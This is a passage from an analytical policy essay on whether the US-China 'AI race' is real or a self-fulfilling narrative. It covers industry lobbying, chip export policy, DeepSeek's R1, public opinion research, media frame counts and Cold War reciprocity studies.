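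AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) follows the same argument through later disputes. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of several antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The next year, a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race with China as a reason to worry about a federal privacy bill.

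In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so it is unclear how much the warning about China influenced his decision.

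Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was exaggerating when she told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one.

Defence contractors have gained too. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive also warns about Chinese AI, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But people who want more regulation also use the threat of Chinese AI to make their case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who argued for American rules in 2023 by warning that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI".

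### OpenAI's letter to the White House

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House fifteen pages of proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. Transformer writes that OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in the letter and invokes it in every policy proposal. The count is right if it includes every name for the country and its ruling party. "China" appears three times, "Chinese" twice, and "PRC" or "CCP" about thirty times.

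Transformer's other claim holds for the letter's five broad strategies, but not for every measure. OpenAI didn't use China to justify digitising government records or letting families spend education savings on training for AI jobs. Its detailed chapter on government use of AI never mentions China, though it refers to "geopolitical competition".

OpenAI invoked Chinese competition most forcefully on copyright, where it had the most to lose. Newspapers and authors were suing the company for training its models on their work without permission. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also wanted the federal government to protect cooperating companies from state rules like those in SB 1047, partly because states could enforce such rules more easily against American companies than against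 Chinese ones. That may be true, but many other American laws are also easier to enforce against American companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a cruder version of the case in 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

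The White House's July 2025 plan discouraged state regulation and promised faster construction of data centres, as OpenAI had asked. OpenAI's letter deserves little of the credit, because it was one of more than 10,000 comments to the White House (2025), Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models, and Trump's January order already aimed at deregulation. OpenAI also wanted to keep a modified version of Biden's three-tier system for deciding which countries could buy advanced chips, but Trump's administration rescinded the system two months after the letter.

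### One premise, two chip policies

Biden's and Trump's officials agreed that the United States was in a race with China but drew opposite conclusions about chips. Biden had restricted China's access to them. Trump promoted exports of American technology, and his administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

They disagreed mainly about what winning meant. Biden's officials feared that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. This fear is part of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing until the leading country can build weapons that neutralise everyone else's defences. If they are right, almost any advanced chip sold to China is dangerous.

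Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said the United States would win when "the world runs on the American technology stack". In his view, refusing to sell a chip may just give Huawei a customer.

Executives' views tended to match their companies' interests. At an event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, said selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

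Transformer's article discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed by a co-founder of Facebook and formerly called Open Philanthropy. It reports that the foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that seem to have influenced Biden's chip policy. The foundation paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article criticises ideas that these groups helped to spread, so there is little sign that the funding softened it. The AI Now Institute isn't neutral either, since it favours the antitrust and privacy laws that the China argument is used to oppose.

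### DeepSeek's R1 as a Sputnik moment

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek's chatbot soon topped the charts in Apple's and Google's app stores, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen, a founder of the firm behind stopsb1047.com, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

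Americans found support in R1 for very different policies:

| Who cited it | Lesson | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | The race is close, and Biden's order had held American companies back | Fewer rules at home |
| Dario Amodei | Democracies need better models than China's | Stronger chip controls |
| OpenAI | The American lead is narrowing, and Beijing could manipulate DeepSeek's models | Bans on some Chinese technology abroad; looser copyright and state rules at home |

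The timing weakens Sacks's argument. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out, before most politicians had heard of the model, so Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already made. R1 also didn't show that the order had slowed anyone down, since OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier, while the order was in force. DeepSeek was regulated too. Abiri notes that China's 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and algorithm registration.

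The lesson for chip controls is harder to settle. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first American controls. Washington did not restrict the H800 until October 2023. Supporters of controls could say that the government had acted too late, while opponents could say that Chinese engineers had learned to be efficient because chips were scarce. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what DeepSeek could have built with unlimited chips.

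Apart from encouraging new American interest in open models, R1 mostly gave Sacks, Amodei and OpenAI support for policies they already favoured.

### When is a self-interested argument right?

A company's warning about a foreign threat can be true even if the company profits from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. But inside information can also make a warning worth hearing, since an AI developer may recognise a rival's progress before officials do.

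One way to judge such an argument is to check its facts. Opponents of American privacy laws have often said that companies in China can use personal data freely. The AI Now Institute points to a growing body of Chinese data-protection law that restricts companies, though it may not restrain the state much.

What people say when the rival changes course can also suggest how much the rival worried them. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, defended large American technology companies by saying that China's were "not going to be broken up". In 2021 Beijing began enforcing antitrust law against its own giants, including Alibaba. That September the American trade group published its paper against the antitrust bills anyway. The lobbyists could fairly have answered that fining companies is different from breaking them up, but people who were mainly worried about Chinese competition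 should have become a little less worried.

Even a real threat may not justify the proposed remedy. *Regulate or Compete?* accepts that regulation might slow American companies, but concludes that the US lead over China and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify safeguards. By that reasoning, the case for safeguards weakens as the lead shrinks.

The dispute over American data centres shows how a true claim can be exaggerated. In May 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" and cited a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a threat. The next month, OpenAI reported that people linked to China had used its models in apparent influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) concluded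 that an "extraordinarily influential force" had joined the dispute.

OpenAI needs data centres, but it can also see how people use its models, so the operations may well have been real. Their existence doesn't show that they persuaded anyone, and residents who worry about their electricity bills have a reason to object without any prompting from Beijing.

### American plans in Chinese debates

It is hard to find a clear public case of a Chinese company or ministry citing an American plan in a request for funding, perhaps because such requests are private. Chinese ministries don't publish their budget bids, and Abiri warns that scholars have to infer Beijing's motives from speeches and successive drafts of rules.

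Abiri finds general appeals to rivalry. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri also thinks competition helped loosen China's rules on generative AI. The 2023 draft would have required a licence before release. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and content controls. The timing fits his explanation, but officials may simply have wanted to help a new industry in a weak economy.

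Wang Li's 2017 article warning about the Third Offset Strategy is the closest parallel to American lobbying. Wang Li's employer, a state-owned defence electronics company, stood to benefit if the armed forces agreed, though it isn't known whether the article helped the company win any contracts.

There is slightly better evidence that an American plan has weakened one side of a Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai when the White House released its plan in July 2025, reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" and said it made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's remark, reported second-hand, but it is plausible because a Chinese official who opposes new safety rules could quote the White House as easily as an American company quotes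 the State Council.

### Does race language change public opinion?

The best-known experiment found little effect from a message in favour of racing. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told American respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

- a national security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
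- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to common humanity

Participants then rated how much they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating more with China. Only Musk's warning clearly changed the ratings, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies and supported both.

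Every respondent, including those who saw no article, had read about an arms race before the experiment began. Zhang and Dafoe therefore tested whether an extra argument changed people's minds, not whether calling AI a race did. Oddly, Musk's warning worked but Hawking's didn't. Three articles and two policies gave six chances to find an effect, so the one clear result could partly be luck.

In more recent polls, many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer do when asked to give up safety rules for it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, found that 43 percent thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important and another 34 percent thought it somewhat important. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters who were made to choose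 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

Americans may be receptive to warnings about falling behind because many think their country is already behind. In Pew's survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent said the United States was. In an earlier survey by Zhang and Dafoe, 52 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States.

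Researchers have also tested the effect of the rivalry in China. Larsen (2021), in *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, registered a plan to ask 2,400 people about privacy after showing some of them a message about either technological competition with the United States or hostile American policies. Lee, Larsen and Wu later reported what seems to be the same experiment in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*. They found that Chinese internet users became more willing to share their personal data when reminded that the two countries' technology industries were separating. Talk of the rivalry may therefore benefit Chinese companies, which Zuckerberg had warned senators would also benefit from stricter American rules on consent.

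## What do measurements of the rhetoric show?

The American press was talking about an AI race before China released its 2017 plan, according to the largest count of such coverage. A newer study of official documents finds that Beijing's language hardened after Washington's did. But that study covers US-China relations in general, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of AI documents alone.

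### Counting the race frame

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. They then looked for terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" and "Sputnik" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They called this way of writing about AI the competition frame and compared it with three others.

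| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

More than 40 percent of the uses of the competition frame came in 2020, mostly because the database held many more articles about AI by then. As a share of AI articles, the frame peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. CSET's earlier study, *Mainframes* (2020), found the same peak in about 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs.

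China's State Council issued its plan two years after the peak, so the plan can't have created the story of an AI race. Zeng's count of Chinese military articles also shows interest already growing in 2015 and 2016. But the plan could still have changed who the race was against. The totals can't show when China became the main opponent, because the competition frame counts articles about Google and Amazon competing for customers together with articles about rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Google was the organisation mentioned most often in these articles, and foreign governments made up only 1.4 percent of the organisations mentioned. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that later researchers separate the two kinds of rivalry.

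The 2015 peak may also be weak evidence about competition in particular, since the killer-robot and job-loss frames peaked in the same year. Journalists who wrote about AI in 2015 may have been more interested in its large consequences, while later coverage included many more routine stories about products and share prices. An open letter that July from AI researchers warning against a "military AI arms race" probably raised the count too, because the search counts a warning against a race as a use of the frame.

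### How good is the count?

To check what the search had missed, the researchers read 250 AI articles in which it had found no frame and judged that six of them (2.4 percent) should have counted. At that rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 framed articles among the roughly 122,000 in which it found no frame, compared with the 3,207 it did find. The true number of framed articles could therefore be nearly twice the published figure, though a sample of 250 allows only a rough estimate. The misses would change the trend only if they were more common in some years than in others.

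The sources are also an unusual sample of the American press. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or 30 percent, so much of what the study measured was companies' publicity about themselves. The New York Times accounts for 105, and the database didn't include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post.

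*Mainframes* is a smaller study but covers more about why people used the frame. Most articles used it to explain the state of the world, and a growing share used it to argue for a change or criticised it. In the United States, the people who most often used it to argue for a change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. The same groups cited China in the disputes over regulation and military spending.

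Both studies end before ChatGPT and the chip controls of 2022, and later work doesn't extend their yearly counts. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared the Washington Post with the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) describes talk of a US-China AI arms race as increasingly prominent over the previous five years. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2018 that Google had returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016. This rough figure is compatible with a 2015 peak in the wider frame, because an exact phrase can spread quickly while its share of a fast-growing body of writing stays flat.

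### Who turned hostile first?

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, an August 2026 preprint, studies governments rather than newspapers. It uses Google's Gemini language model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side described the other. According to the abstract, Washington's language became adversarial in March 2018 and Beijing's in May 2019, and both stayed that way.

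The United States published its Section 301 report on Chinese technology policy in March 2018. The fourteen-month gap fits other evidence that Beijing at first tried to calm the dispute, such as Xinhua's silence about Made in China 2025 from June 2018. By May 2019 trade talks had broken down, and that month the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and restricted sales to Huawei.

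The preprint also finds that earlier confrontational statements by the United States predicted Beijing's hostility, while three ways China talked about itself, in terms of nationalism, capability and interests, did not. If that result holds up, it counts against the view that China's posture hardened simply because the country had become stronger and more nationalistic.

### How a test of prediction works

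Tests of this kind usually follow a method that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. Suppose researchers score the hostility of official statements in Arvonia and Belmark, the two invented rivals, on a scale of 0 to 10 each month. They then forecast Belmark's score in two ways. The first uses only Belmark's past scores and assumes that this month's will equal last month's. The second averages the two countries' scores from last month.

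| Month | Arvonia's score | Belmark's score | Forecast from Belmark's past | Forecast from both countries' past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | | |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The first forecast misses by 2.2 points on average and the second by 0.4, so Arvonia's words help predict Belmark's, even after allowing for Belmark's habit of repeating itself. A real test would need far more than five forecasts. Researchers use a computer to find the best weights for each forecast, usually include several past months, and check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. They can also run the test the other way, to see whether Belmark's words predict Arvonia's.

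Now suppose that neither government reads the other's statements, and both are reacting to clashes between their fishing fleets. Arvonia's president comments within days, while Belmark's ministries take a month to agree on a text. The table could contain the same numbers, because Arvonia's words would still come first. But if Arvonia's president stopped talking, Belmark's statements would not change. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) explains that, in general, two series can pass Granger's test because a third drives both, even though changing one would not change the other.

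The trade war poses a harder version of this problem. American officials usually announced tariffs before imposing them, so hostile American statements would predict a harder Chinese posture even if Beijing reacted only to the tariffs. The statements would then still be useful for forecasting, as the preprint found, but softer American language would have changed little unless Washington had also dropped the tariffs. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding tariffs, sanctions and crises to both forecasts, but this accounts only for the events they think to include.

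The result about China's self-image has a different weakness. A country's sense of its own strength tends to change over years, so it is a poor predictor of whether next week's statement will be harsher than this week's. Growing confidence could have made Chinese officials readier to answer any American provocation, and the test could still show an effect only from the provocation. Public documents are also an imperfect guide to what leaders privately believe about their country.

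A government can also respond before its rival says anything. If Belmark knows that Arvonia will publish a hostile plan in July and denounces the plan in June, Belmark's words will predict Arvonia's, and the test will wrongly indicate that Arvonia was responding to Belmark. This could easily happen with AI strategies, since a rival may know months ahead that one is coming.

### The same test in the Cold War

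Political scientists used such tests on great powers long before language models existed. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) studied the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used three data sets that score reported events, from friendly visits to military threats, for cooperation and hostility. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour from the recent behaviour of the others together, so it can also detect a response to a third country.

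They found that all three powers tended to respond in kind. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) give the fullest account of their results in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, and report that none of the three became more cooperative after receiving hostile messages. This fits poorly with the deterrence model, in which firmness makes a rival ease off, though deterrence may work mostly by preventing hostile acts, which then never enter the data. The third country mattered only in the relationship between China and the Soviet Union, which became more hostile to each other when either improved its relations with the United States.

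Governments also acted out of habit. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman described the powers' behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, the tendency of governments to keep doing what they did last month. Goldstein's later study of the United States and China, quoted by Crescenzi and colleagues, found "weak reciprocal responses and strong inertia in foreign policy", with each country returning less than it received.

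The Cold War studies make the 2026 preprint plausible but less surprising than its abstract suggests. China and the United States were already answering each other's hostility in kind decades before the trade war. The studies also give a reason to reverse the preprint's question and ask whether Chinese statements harden the American posture, since a spiral requires both sides to respond. If only China is responding, American hostility must come from something else, such as domestic politics or Chinese actions that were not announced in speeches.

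Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward also studied the three powers in 1990, using similar data, and disagreed with Goldstein and Freeman. Reviewers describe their short-term results differently. Crescenzi and colleagues say the study found no evidence of short-term reciprocity, while David (2000), in *Routine, Response, or Rational Expectations?*, says it found action and reaction in the short term, with learned expectations about the rival governing the long term. The reviewers agree that, over the long term, each pair of powers had a normal level of hostility and drifted back to it after a crisis. If rivals behave like that, a burst of angry statements about AI may fade without changing either side's policy.

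Reciprocity is also a poor guide to whether a relationship will improve or worsen. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) applied the method to computer-coded events for twelve pairings of states and other parties. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict answered each other in kind, but this did not predict whether they became more or less cooperative over the long run.

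### A test for AI documents

Researchers could now run this kind of test on AI policy, because Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, have built most of what it requires. They collected official web pages about China from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published between 2009 and early 2025, and split them into 24,848 passages. A language model labels each statement or action by subject, including science and technology, and by attitude, meaning whether it is cooperative or hostile. It also records the motive the government gives, such as a threat or an economic interest, and whether the policy is an intention or already under way. On 356 examples that three doctoral students had labelled by hand, the model was about 96 percent accurate on attitude and 91 percent on motive, though it did worse on some individual motives.

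The collection contains no Chinese government texts. A test of AI strategies would need them in the original Chinese, because translation can change how ambitious a plan sounds. It would also need speeches, ministry guidance and press conferences, because the two governments have published only a few dozen major AI documents since 2014, too few for statistical analysis.

The forecasts should account for each side's tariffs, export controls and other actions, as well as technical surprises such as AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1. Researchers should try to predict AI statements in countries that have no quarrel with either power, such as Brazil. If American talk about China predicts Brazil's statements as well as China's, both countries are probably responding to the technology. Researchers should also repeat the test on budgets and procurement, because Beijing can drop a phrase and keep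 funding the policy, as it did with Made in China 2025.

Even then, the test would work best for the daily exchange of statements and would be of little use for studying a single document such as the AI+ plan.

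## Is there a race, or does talk of a race create one?

People who say that the United States and China are in an AI race may be making any of four claims:

- the two countries compete in AI
- they are in a military arms race
- both governments are racing to build AGI
- the winner will gain lasting dominance

The two countries compete, but that doesn't mean they are in an arms race, that both governments want to reach AGI first, or that a lead would last. Talk of a race might still push the two governments into a contest for AGI that neither had planned.

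### What the two countries compete over

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of race language but accepted that it partly reflected real changes. Research groups were competing for a small pool of talent, and China had announced that it wanted to lead in AI.

Far more money is at stake now. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chinese developers are close behind despite spending much less. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that in early December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The real gap could be wider, because his comparison leaves out models that American companies haven't released.

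Who is ahead depends on the field. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in software agents and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. It is also unclear whether China deserves its reputation for adopting AI quickly, since CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys of adoption contradict one another.

### Military AI and the meaning of "arms race"

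In 2021 Paul Scharre of CNAS tested the phrase "arms race" against a definition that Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979. Under that definition, an arms race involves two countries of roughly comparable strength whose defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must also grow abnormally fast because of the rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

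Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and rivalry, but not the one about money. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the organisation whose culture can absorb the technology has the advantage.

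Wallace's test works better for battleships than for software. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent in one year through AI alone, the Pentagon would have had to increase its AI spending from $5 billion to $75 billion. Two countries could transform their armed forces with AI for far less than that and never meet the definition. Military AI spending has grown fast when measured separately. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for 2024, which must rest on a narrower count than Bloomberg's, implies growth of about 31 percent a year since 2021, before adjusting for inflation. But spending on a new technology usually grows quickly from a small base, even without a rival.

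Scharre thought "security dilemma" was a better term, but he still saw serious risks. If one side's automated weapons decide faster, the other may automate too, until people can no longer control the fighting. He also feared that armed forces would skip tests to get AI into service first. Since then, the Pentagon has moved closer to what he feared. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a variety of military systems because "speed wins". He said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably pursue the goals people intended. His order shows that the United States is racing, whatever its budget shares, but it doesn't show that China's armed forces are.

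### Is Beijing trying to reach AGI first?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in 2025 than he had in 2018. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. He also co-wrote the research behind much of Transformer's article on technology lobbying, so that article doesn't independently confirm his view.

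Kyle Chan's work gives Ó hÉigeartaigh some support. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan writes that Chinese developers concentrate on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them and building AI into machines. Matt Sheehan's account of the 2017 plan, under which provinces and cities did the important work, also describes a policy aimed at spreading AI rather than at a single breakthrough.

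A Chinese AI expert said at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025 that large Chinese companies were pursuing AGI, but that the idea wasn't driving Communist Party policy or most investment, according to Kulacki's *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025). His remarks are useful but second-hand, and Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, hosted the meeting to encourage cooperation.

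There is also evidence on the other side. Chan names two exceptions to his own account, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba head Eddie Wu, who both talk about AGI. These are large exceptions because the two men run two of China's most important AI developers. China's latest Five-Year Plan includes one clause on exploring paths to general AI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

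*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, finds it far from clear that a race between the governments has begun. It notes that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's travel warning and its draft export controls of October 2026 weaken that point somewhat, though Beijing may simply want to stop foreigners from buying its companies and hiring its engineers.

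The most important question is why Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency. Chan attributes it partly to official policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If policy is the main cause, Beijing might stay out of a race even with plenty of chips. If the shortage is the main cause, Chinese companies may want AGI as much as American ones do but have fewer chips and less capital to pursue it. A laboratory short of chips would work hard on efficiency whether or not it wanted AGI, so its focus on efficiency is weak evidence of its ambitions.

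American policy isn't consistent either. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among those who say that democracies must reach AGI before authoritarian states. But the White House left AGI out of its 2025 plan, and Trump's administration has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Those chips could help China catch up, so the administration would be unlikely to allow the sales if its overriding aim were to reach AGI first.

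### Would a lead last?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think that AI has no finish line and that any lead will be short. The race to the moon ended when Americans landed there, but an AI company that releases a better model shows everyone else what is possible. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret, but DeepSeek released R1 within months. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled its models using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies and so has reason to stress the copying, but its figures are specific.

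Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the knowledge lies in factories and skilled workers as much as in documents. AI depends on those chips, so the United States and its allies could keep a longer lead in hardware even if rivals caught up with their models every few months.

The best argument for lasting dominance is still that AI may take over AI research. If AI made an American company's research ten times faster, the company's three-month lead would equal two and a half years of work at the old pace. The lead would keep growing only if Chinese companies failed to automate their own research soon afterwards, or if each improvement made the next one easier. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They may be right, but past technologies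 are an uncertain guide here because none of them could carry out the research needed to improve itself.

A country with a technical lead would also have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and his co-authors cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even such a system. Unless it could disarm China, the United States might be far ahead and still unable to dictate to it.

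### The case for acting as if there is a race

In *Promethean Rivalry*, written for Scharre's think tank, CNAS, Drexel argues that a race for dominance is already under way and that the United States must extend its lead. He worries about automated warfare, state surveillance, genetic engineering, and accidents with AI in dangerous fields such as biology, and he thinks Beijing is unlikely to cooperate on any of them. His case doesn't depend on AGI. He considers a large American lead safer than a balance because, if the two countries were nearly equal, each would be tempted to relax its standards to keep up.

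Drexel makes a serious point about surveillance, where China has invested heavily and American companies have often helped authoritarian customers abroad. But he notes that America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived. If a lead in AI is equally brief, the near-equality he fears will come anyway, and the United States will need some of the agreements he considers unlikely.

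Other advocates of racing say that the United States would be too late if it waited for proof of China's intentions. They argue that Beijing could decide to pursue AGI in a week and keep the decision secret, whereas the United States would need years to build the data centres and power stations required to respond. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did than accept that American racing might provoke China to race.

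The argument justifies some precautions. With China three months behind, a government that waited a year for conclusive evidence could lose its lead. But the argument supports secure laboratories, good intelligence and spare computing power better than it supports dropping safety rules, since a country gains little by reaching AGI first if it can't control what it has built.

The reasoning applies equally well in Beijing. A Chinese planner can't prove that Washington will never use AGI against China, and American officials talk about dominance in public. If both governments treat the lack of proof as a reason to race, they will race even if neither wanted to. Something similar happened in the 1940s. As McInerney notes, citing Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, the United States built nuclear weapons largely because of mistaken beliefs, first that Nazi Germany was ahead and later that the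 Soviet Union was. The scientists who feared a German bomb couldn't have known they were wrong, but the weapons remained after the reason for building them was gone.

### Older fears of Asia

McInerney argues that American talk of an AI race also draws on prejudice. One strand presents the rivalry as a clash between irreconcilable civilisations. She quotes a correspondent for the National Security Commission on AI who traced China's advantage to Confucius and the "docility" of its citizens, and an Air Force general who said that American society had a moral compass because it was Judeo-Christian. Another strand is the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear that people from Asia would overrun the West. McInerney calls the AI version "Yellow Techno-Peril".

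Her best comparison is with Japan in the 1980s, the decade of the Fifth Generation alarm. Japan was a democracy and an ally, yet many Americans voiced similar fears about its technology. In 1982 two men angry about lost jobs in Detroit's car industry killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman who had no connection to Japan or its cars.

People who worry about China can reply that their concern is with its government, not its people. Drexel criticizes an authoritarian regime, and McInerney herself accepts that criticism of the Communist Party's violence is legitimate. *How China threat narratives feed anti-Asian racism and how to fight back* also distinguishes fair criticism of Beijing from exaggerated stories about China.

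The reply is right in principle, since an objection to selling chips to the Chinese army would apply equally to any hostile army. But American officials haven't always observed the distinction. The Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022 was supposed to catch economic spies. An MIT Technology Review investigation cited by McInerney found that 88 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed barring Chinese citizens from graduate visas in science and technology, whatever their views of the Party.

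McInerney chose her examples from American coverage that she found through daily Google alerts for terms such as "AI arms race". Her method can show that this language exists, but not how common it is. Prejudice may lead people to accept a claim about Chinese laboratories on weaker evidence than they would demand for a claim about another country, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### The self-fulfilling argument, step by step

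Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. Later writers have connected the two more directly. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Rendall and his co-authors wrote in October 2026 that China doesn't yet seem to be racing but may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

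1. China's government is not now racing to AGI.
2. Influential Americans say that there is a race and that their country must win it.
3. Chinese leaders take this as evidence of what the United States will do.
4. They conclude that American AGI would endanger China and that racing is their best response.
5. They move money, chips and researchers into a race for AGI.
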